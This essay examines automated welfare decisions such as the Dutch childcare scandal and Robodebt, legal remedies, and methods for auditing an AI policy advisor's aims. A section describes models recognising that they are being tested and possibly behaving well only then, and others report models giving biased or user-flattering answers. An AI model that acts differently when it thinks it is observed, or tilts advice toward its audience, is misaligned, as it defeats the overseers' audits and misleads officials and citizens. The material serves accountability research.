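The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked those with the highest scores. The model took into account whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the country's data protection authority later fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its discriminatory use of nationality data. The officials checking an application couldn't see why it had a high score.

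The model only selected parents for checks, and officials' later actions caused most of the harm. If a signature was missing, or a parent hadn't paid a small part of the childcare bill, officials could demand back the whole year's allowance. Some families suddenly owed tens of thousands of euros. The authority also accused many parents of intent or gross negligence, which disqualified them from an ordinary repayment plan.

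Parents had a right to appeal, but the authority often didn't tell them what they had done wrong, and some who asked for their files received pages of blacked-out text. Those who reached the highest administrative court usually lost, even if the hearing was fair, because the rule itself was unjust. Until October 2019, the court accepted that the law required repayment in full.

Pressure from outside the appeals system ended it. A lawyer for some parents, a few members of parliament and journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws spent years forcing the release of documents. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry concluded that parents had suffered an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned the following month. The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and owes each at least €30,000.

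### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme, which used no machine learning, compared the income people had declared while on benefits with the income their employers had reported to the tax office, often as a single figure for the year. If the two didn't match and the person didn't explain why, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over the period it covered.

Suppose a woman earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for 13 fortnights. She correctly declared no income for those fortnights. The system divided A$13,000 by 26 and treated her as having earned A$500 every fortnight. If her benefit should have fallen by 50 cents for every dollar she earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would appear to have been overpaid A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all. A 10% penalty would bring the bill to A$2,860, although she owed nothing.

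In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the Federal Court of Australia found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion in this way from about 433,000 people. The government collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000.

A royal commission later examined why the scheme was so hard to contest, and Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints its overview. Before Robodebt, officials reviewed about 20,000 mismatched files a year and, where necessary, asked employers for details before claiming a debt. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier, even though the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. In the pilots, only about 40% of people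 got in touch. Officials used behavioural science to design the letters, and deliberately left out the compliance team's phone number so that people would have to respond online. Behavioural techniques that can nudge people into saving for a pension can also make it harder for them to object.

Some people did appeal and win, and tribunal members ruled repeatedly that averaging couldn't prove a debt. But according to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the department rejected their reasoning and went on averaging. It didn't appeal against these rulings to the tribunal's higher level, where the cases would have become public. So a successful appeal cancelled one person's debt without changing the rule for anyone else.

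A test case in the Federal Court stopped the scheme. In November 2019 the government conceded that averaging alone was not enough to establish a debt. By then, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme notes, the scheme had continued through almost three years of heavy public criticism. In 2020 the government reduced the averaged debts to zero and agreed to settle a class action. The law firm worked on a no-win, no-fee basis, and the judge doubted that anyone could have brought the case otherwise. In June 2026 a court approved a further A$475 million for about 125,000 registered claimants, according to The New Daily's *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The judge thanked two mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices.

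The Dutch and Australian models are better evidence of how governments treat people who object than of what today's AI would do, because neither was a modern language model and neither advised a minister. A language model could help someone in this position understand a decision and write an appeal, but it could also help a department write a convincing defence of a debt that doesn't exist.

### Rights against a decision

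The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers some protection against systems like these. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. Where an organisation relies on a contract or consent, people can ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision. Governments mostly rely on the last exception, so what people can do about a government decision depends on the safeguards in the law that authorises it.

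A department might try to avoid Article 22 by having an official approve every recommendation from the software. The EU's Court of Justice made this harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score, and SCHUFA argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a fraud score could count as an automated decision if it largely determines what officials do about a family's benefits, but probably not if they actually weigh other evidence.

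Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with an AI's help. It applies to uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing eligibility for public benefits. Someone who thinks such a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't entitle them to a new decision. A Dutch parent could have used it to find out that a risk score had singled her out, but it wouldn't have changed the rule about repaying everything.

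Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus, that postpones the main rules for these high-risk uses to December 2027 at the latest. The proposal did not change Article 86, but the postponed rules include the one that defines a high-risk system, so it is unclear how much people can use the right before then.

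Britain has loosened its own version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally leave significant decisions to software, as long as people can contest the result and have a human review it. The Act keeps stricter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health records, as most decisions about support for disabled adults would.

### Challenging advice on a general policy

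All these rights belong to people affected by a particular decision, so they don't help anyone challenge the advice behind a general policy. If an AI advisor persuades a minister to replace personal budgets with automatic support, it hasn't decided anything about a particular person and may not have used any personal data. Advising ministers isn't on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses either. A disabled woman could later ask why the software had given her 12 hours of help a week, but not why the advisor had counted her right to dispute those hours as an administrative cost.

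Robodebt went wrong at this earlier stage. In February 2015, officials told ministers that the scheme would need a change in the law. By early March, the proposal for the cabinet said that no new law was needed. It didn't mention averaging and falsely claimed that the way of assessing income would stay the same. Welfare groups and lawyers would probably have spotted the problem at once, but they couldn't see the February advice or the March proposal, and nobody had consulted them.

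A government could close much of this gap by publishing an AI advisor's advice before acting on it. To be useful, the publication would have to include:

- the advisor's objective, with the official's instructions and the measures used to compare options
- the options it rejected, and why
- what it assumed about the people affected, such as how many would appeal.

People would also need enough time to respond, and the minister would have to answer their main objections. Pettit's argument requires that people have some chance of changing the decision, as well as a chance to complain about it. If the minister had no duty to answer, publication could easily fail as New Zealand's wellbeing statements did.

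British courts already expect something similar in some consultations. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against Haringey, a London borough that had consulted residents about cutting their help with council tax as if there were no alternative. The council had rejected other options, such as raising the tax or using its reserves, and the court held that fairness required it to mention them. But public bodies don't have to consult on every policy, and a council could satisfy this ruling without revealing that an AI had ranked the options. Courts can also strike down a scheme after it becomes law, which is a valuable safeguard but a slow one. In 2020 a Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system that linked government records to flag possible fraud, because the law behind it was too opaque to protect people's privacy.

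Ministers will object that they need to consider unpopular options in private. This is a good reason to protect frank conversations with officials, who may fear for their careers, but a weaker reason to protect an AI advisor's output. Still, officials might avoid asking the advisor about an unpopular option if the question would be made public. A government could keep early exploration private and publish only the analysis behind its final proposal. Officials could then run the advisor until it gave the answer they wanted, so they would also have to disclose the other runs and how much the ranking had varied. Some governments won't accept even that. Australia's royal commission recommended ending the blanket exemption of cabinet documents from freedom of information law, and the government refused.

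Publication also helps people who are already organised the most. Few disabled adults will read a technical appendix, and those who are worst off are probably the least likely to. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that the government consult the main advocacy bodies before it changes the social security system, and that it consider legal centres' public interest work when it decides their funding. A council could go further and pay a panel of randomly chosen service users to question the advisor before the council makes a decision. The panel could have the advisor rank the options again with different weights. If automatic support ranked first only when the right of appeal was counted as a cost, the panel could ask the minister to defend that assumption while people still had the right.

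## How could an auditor tell what an advisor aims at?

If a government publishes its advisor's objective, people can challenge it, but the advisor may not pursue that objective in practice. An auditor could look for a mismatch by comparing the documents that state the aim, the advisor's recommendations, and what happens to citizens afterwards.

### Reading the documents

The auditor would start by collecting the department's instructions to the advisor, the measures it uses to compare options, the developer's rules and the contract. These can contradict one another. The department might instruct the advisor to protect people's right to dispute decisions, while the scoring sheet ranks options by WELLBYs per pound and has no column for disputes.

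Documents can also be too vague to state an aim. To check, the auditor could give two people the same documents and 20 pairs of policies, and ask them separately which policy in each pair better fits the stated aim. If both guessed at random, they would agree on about ten pairs. If they agree on only slightly more than that, the department hasn't stated an aim, and the auditor has nothing to compare the advisor's behaviour with.

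Much official guidance is about procedure, so it wouldn't help those readers. *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?*, an April 2026 inquiry by the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, reviews guidance in Britain, Germany and Switzerland. Britain's AI Playbook tells officials to "review and validate AI outputs", which assumes they can identify what the AI contributed. The German guidelines call for human oversight but let each authority decide which steps can use AI without making the results untraceable. An official could follow both without asking which outcomes the advisor favours.

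### Scoring chatbots on human agency

To audit behaviour, one could start with an existing test. Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025), in *HumanAgencyBench*, measured how well chatbots support their users' agency through six behaviours:

- asking for crucial information that a request leaves out
- going along with a user's unusual values instead of steering them towards conventional ones
- correcting a false statement in the user's message
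- leaving important life decisions to the user
- helping users work out an answer for themselves when they ask for that
- declining to become the user's partner, friend or professional adviser.

Language models write and mark the tests. For each behaviour, GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 messages from imaginary users and rated their quality. The researchers kept the best 2,000, grouped them into 500 clusters of similar messages and used the most central message in each. Another model, o3, marked every reply out of ten, deducting points for listed faults. For example, if a statistics student asks for guidance without the solution, a chatbot loses seven points for giving the final answer and four for asking no guiding questions.

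The 25 chatbots did poorly, with average scores ranging from 24% for asking clarifying questions to 42% for respecting unusual values. Anthropic's models supported agency most overall, but they had the lowest score of any developer for respecting unusual values (25%). They scored 60% on leaving important decisions to the user, compared with 18% for xAI's. Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% on refusing relationships with users, while the newer Claude 4 models scored between 12% and 24%. A ministry that asked for "the model that best supports agency" would therefore have to specify which behaviour it meant.

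The marking seems fairly sound. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, o3 scored 0.58 against the human raters' average, while individual raters scored only 0.32 against the average of the others. The second figure also shows how much people disagree about what supports agency.

Each test consists of one message in English and one reply, so it can't detect influence that builds up over a conversation. The tests of unusual values use examples such as a love of palindromes because Sturgeon and colleagues wanted to avoid moral and political disputes, but those disputes are most of what a ministry deals with. The researchers also warn developers not to treat the scores as a target.

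The main problem for a government is that the benchmark measures the agency of the user, who in a ministry is an official rather than one of the citizens affected. Sharma and colleagues also studied only users, and left for future research how people might use AI to disempower others.

A newer benchmark uses longer conversations. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent models in 48,540 conversations of up to six turns. Another model played a user who pushed for bad behaviour, such as a learner who insists that the chatbot choose a course for them. In tests of agency and purpose, the chatbots showed the desirable behaviour 56% of the time and avoided the undesirable behaviour 44% of the time. In tests of learning, the figures were 46% and 16%. Experts reviewed a sample, and in 83% of cases the majority agreed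 with the model that had marked the conversations. Ordinary users don't usually try to make a chatbot fail, so failures are probably less common in real use. This benchmark, too, considers only the user's agency.

### Changing a name in the request

AlgorithmWatch ran tests that are closer to an official's work. In one, a policy analyst asked a model to draft replies to two emails about AI regulation and to state which position the evidence supported. The model's draft to the office of Saskia Esken, of the centre-left SPD, described the evidence as favouring strong regulation, while its draft to the office of Friedrich Merz, of the centre-right CDU, described it as favouring caution, both with "medium" confidence.

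AlgorithmWatch attributes the reversal to the change of politician, but each email also included that office's concerns about regulation. The model's answers may simply have matched what each office wrote. An auditor has to change only the name to isolate its effect.

Another test varied the source of an argument. A model rated the strength of a case for nuclear power at 0.78 out of 1 when it was attributed to an economic institute at the university ETH Zurich, and at 0.58 when it was attributed to the Swiss Energy Foundation, which opposes nuclear power. The model treated it as implausible that the foundation would argue this. One could equally conclude that an argument must be strong if it has persuaded an opponent.

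These were small tests, and AlgorithmWatch acknowledges that similar changes often had no such effect. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) reports 26 runs of the tests of sources, using two older models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o. The rating never changed in eight of those runs. Most runs attributed the same text to seven sources in a single conversation, so earlier ratings could have influenced later ones.

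Loi, who also worked on the inquiry, then ran a larger study with 2,976 ratings from six systems, each rating made in a separate conversation. GPT-6 Sol rated an argument about national security 0.36 when the source was CODEPINK, an anti-war group, and 0.64 when it was College Republicans. It rated an argument about civil rights 0.74 and 0.72, respectively, with the same two sources. The effect of a source depended on the argument, so an auditor who tried each minister's name on only one topic could easily miss the effect. Some systems, including GPT-4o, showed little effect for any pair of sources tested.

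### Measuring the exchange rate

None of these tests shows how much wellbeing an advisor would give up to protect people's agency. An auditor could estimate this with a method from *Utility Engineering* (2025), which had models choose between pairs of outcomes many times, swapped the order of the options, and fitted a formula to the choices. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it might deny this preference if asked directly.

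For an AI advisor, the auditor could write several hundred pairs of policies for the same 10,000 disabled adults. All would cost the same, but they would differ at random in how many WELLBYs they produced a year and how many people could appeal to an independent body. *Left Leaning Models* (2025) varied the features of economic policies in a similar way to see how a model judged them. The auditor would ask the advisor to recommend one policy from each pair and then fit

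ln(p / (1 − p)) = a × ΔW + b × ΔR

where p is the probability that the advisor recommends the first policy, ΔW is how many more WELLBYs that policy produces than the second, and ΔR is how many thousand more people it lets appeal. The exchange rate is b/a, the number of WELLBYs the advisor would give up so that 1,000 more people could appeal.

Suppose a is 0.01 and b is 0.4. The exchange rate is then 40 WELLBYs, which at £13,000 each values one person's right of appeal at £520 a year. If one policy lets all 10,000 people appeal but produces 300 fewer WELLBYs than a policy with no appeals, the formula gives

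0.01 × (−300) + 0.4 × 10 = 1

and the advisor recommends the policy with appeals about 73% of the time.

The auditor would then repeat the test with reworded descriptions and with different ministers named. If naming a minister known for cutting costs reduced b to 0.1, the rate would fall to 10 WELLBYs and the advisor would recommend the same policy only 12% of the time. If the department had published a minimum rate of 30 WELLBYs, it would know that its advisor met that standard for one minister but not for another.

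The ratio is more informative than either weight alone because, as *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, multiplying all the weights by the same number doesn't change the exchange rates. An erratic advisor and a decisive one can therefore value appeals equally. If the department has set a floor for agency instead of a rate, the auditor should include policies that fall below the floor but offer enormous gains in wellbeing, and check that the advisor never recommends them.

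Models' choices may not be stable enough to give a precise exchange rate. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments with different risks and returns. The models ranked the investments consistently, but moving an option on the list, or adding one that was clearly worse than another, changed how strongly they preferred one investment to another. These shifts matter most when two options are almost equally attractive, which is where an auditor measures the exchange rate. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found that several rankings predicted a model's choices better than one did. The auditor should therefore publish the range of rates across wordings and orders, because an average of 40 could conceal one rate of 10 and another of 70.

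Forced choices may also differ from the advice a model gives in practice. Pradhan and colleagues found that Muse Glimmer 30B took a strong position on 73% of policy questions when forced to choose, but never expressed its own view in 282 policy replies to users. Claude Sonnet 5 never expressed its own view in its replies either, but it took a strong position on only 4% of the forced-choice questions, so an auditor who read only the replies would miss this difference between the models.

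A second version of the test could use ordinary requests that don't mention the conflict between wellbeing and agency. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) includes one such request, from a person who has decided to cash out a retirement account to buy a food truck and wants help with the paperwork. An auditor could ask the advisor for a one-page briefing on two care policies and have readers who don't know the purpose of the test judge which policy it favours.

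Even then, an advisor could pass the test and still give biased advice in real work. The auditor supplies the figures in the test, but outside it the advisor often estimates them itself. An advisor that values appeals at the published rate will still recommend against them if it predicts that 50 people will appeal when the true number is 500. The auditor should compare the advisor's past predictions with what happened.

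### When a model recognises the test

An advisor might recognize an audit that uses several hundred nearly identical pairs of policies, because they don't look like anything an official would type. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of conversations and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the models would pick out the test 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were better at this than their predecessors.

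If an advisor protected appeals only when it thought it was being tested, it would pass any behavioural audit it recognised. But models that recognise a test don't always behave differently. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. The paper still calls recognition "the blind spot of any behavioral instrument". *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that refused to issue an assessment because the model so often remarked that it was being tested.

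Training a model to behave well can make the problem harder to detect. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI that reduced covert misbehaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from models noticing that they were being tested.

The best defence is to make the tests from real work. An auditor could take requests that officials have already sent, like those *GovChat* collected, change one detail in each, and send them through the department's usual account. Independent readers could also estimate an exchange rate from the advisor's real briefings. If the rate was 15 WELLBYs in the briefings and 40 in the tests, the department should trust the 15 and find out why the two differ.

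An auditor can learn more with access to a model's internal workings. Pradhan and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Ministral 14B, which follows its users' political views almost perfectly. The classifier predicted which side the model itself would choose with 88% accuracy, against a baseline of 53%. Auditors can only do this with models whose developers share the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves.

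### What happens to citizens

Even if an advisor values appeals highly in every briefing, citizens may still be unable to get a wrong decision changed, because officials ignore its advice or the appeals system doesn't work. An auditor therefore also needs to measure results, though Goodhart's law applies to these measures as much as to satisfaction scores.

| Indicator | What it could show | How a government could game it |
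|---|---|---|
| Appeals and reversals | Whether people can get decisions changed | Settle the strongest cases privately, so they don't count as reversals |
| Time to a remedy | Whether help comes soon enough to matter | Start the clock late, or leave unresolved cases out of the average |
| Turnout | Whether people think voting is worthwhile | Hold several elections on one day |
| Options put to ministers | Whether the advisor narrows the choice | Add options that nobody would pick |
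| Departures from the advice | Whether officials use their own judgement | Reject a few minor recommendations |

Appeal figures are hard to interpret even when nobody games them. Suppose a council makes 10,000 decisions, 200 people appeal and 150 of them win. That 75% reversal rate could mean that the appeals body is fair, that the council makes many mistakes, or that only people with very strong cases bother to appeal. Independent reviewers could recheck 500 randomly chosen decisions. If 50 are wrong, the council has probably made about 1,000 mistakes (between roughly 740 and 1,260, allowing for chance), and appeals have corrected only about 15% of them.

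The council could still improve this figure by having reviewers check only whether officials followed the rules. In the Dutch childcare scandal, the rule itself was unjust, so such a review would have approved many of the worst decisions. Robodebt suggests also checking whether the department corrects similar cases after it loses an appeal.

Delays are easier to measure accurately. If a council resolves 60 of 100 appeals in two months and leaves the other 40 open after a year, the average for closed cases is two months, which leaves out the 40 people still waiting. The auditor should count from the day the decision takes effect and also report how many cases are still open after six months.

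Turnout is a poor indicator of what an advisor does. Robodebt ran for four years in Australia, where voting is compulsory and more than 90% of registered voters take part in federal elections. Turnout can also rise because people are angry. A fall in turnout might be an indirect sign that people had given up on politics altogether, but an auditor couldn't trace it to one piece of software.

Counting the options a minister receives is only slightly better, since a list of eight can contain seven bad ones. Before the advisor starts work, the auditor could ask the people affected to name the option they most want considered. If disabled adults ask for a budget with a right of appeal and the minister never sees that option, the advisor or an official has removed it, and the records should show which of them did.

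How often officials depart from advice can also mislead an auditor. Officials will almost never depart from the advice of an advisor that repeats what they already think, however little it influences them. It helps if officials record their own choice before they see the advice. Suppose an official and the advisor initially agree on 70 decisions out of 100, and the official later switches to the advisor's choice on 24 of the other 30. The official followed the advice 94% of the time but gave way in 80% of disagreements, and the second figure is more revealing. Some of those changes may have been sensible, so an auditor should read the reasons. An official could also defeat the measure by looking at the advice before recording a choice.

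Even accurate indicators won't show that the advisor caused a change, since a new minister or a smaller budget could have caused it instead. If a government introduced the advisor in a random half of its councils first, an auditor could compare those councils with the rest.

### Getting the records

Auditors need records that governments have mostly been reluctant to release. In Britain, the magazine *New Scientist* used a freedom of information request in 2025 to obtain the ChatGPT prompts of Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary. The seven prompts included questions about which podcasts he should appear on and why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI. According to AlgorithmWatch, the government later rejected requests for broader lists of prompts as "vexatious".

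Kyle's prompts set a useful precedent, but an auditor could tell little from them about what ChatGPT aimed at. The auditor would also need ChatGPT's answers and the documents Kyle produced with them.

In 2026 the British government said in response to another request that Kyle's successor, Liz Kendall, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had not used chatbots for ministerial business since they took office. Tech.eu notes that both use AI outside work, and that Narayan reportedly uses ChatGPT in a personal capacity for "core research" and background information.

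Germany's digital ministry similarly told AlgorithmWatch that its minister, Karsten Wildberger, had not used chatbots in that role. Wildberger had told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often spends one or two hours a day with Claude, structuring his thoughts. The research ministry also denied any official use by its minister, and the Chancellery had not replied to a January request when AlgorithmWatch published its *Summary* of the inquiry.

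These answers may all be accurate if "official" refers to the account a minister uses. But a minister who works out a policy on a private account is still making policy. A better rule would cover any conversation that informs a public decision, whoever pays for the account. A government could give the logs to an auditor in confidence and publish only the findings, to leave ministers room to explore unpopular options.

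Public registers save auditors from having to request records one at a time. Britain publishes Algorithmic Transparency Records, Germany has an online marketplace of government AI projects, and Switzerland has a project database. AlgorithmWatch found them useful for learning which tools exist, but they give only a limited picture of how those tools influence decisions.

Register entries also go out of date. Redbox, a chatbot that the British government built for officials, had more than 6,000 users in summer 2025, but by October the government was winding it down as departments moved to products such as Microsoft Copilot. A register entry would help an auditor more if it included the advisor's objective, standing instructions, model version and latest exchange rate, and if the department had to update it whenever any of these changed.

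### Letting auditors inside

Some of the evidence is inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic argued that it couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some information could help malicious actors or competitors, so it would let outsiders examine the information and report their conclusions. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require some redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors. Like Anthropic, it can redact confidential information, and it can ask the assessors to delay publication.

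The first results of such access came in November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect information that could help other developers. METR could say that evidence had been redacted and which of its findings depended on it, so readers at least know which findings they must take on trust.

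SE Gyges (2026) had already argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR was neither independent enough nor large enough for the job, and that Anthropic could withdraw its access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Its openness about the redactions suggests that it isn't merely protecting Anthropic, but an auditor still has a reason to avoid causing trouble for a company that can withdraw its access.

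A government could copy the right to look inside and to describe what has been redacted, but give the power of access to someone the audited body can't dismiss. A national audit office that answers to parliament would be a natural choice, though it would need to hire people who understand language models. It would also need access to the department and the developer. The department has the instructions and the logs, but only the developer can explain how it trained the model. A department that rents a closed model also has no weights to hand over, so it would have to write the auditor's access into the contract before its officials come to depend on the product.
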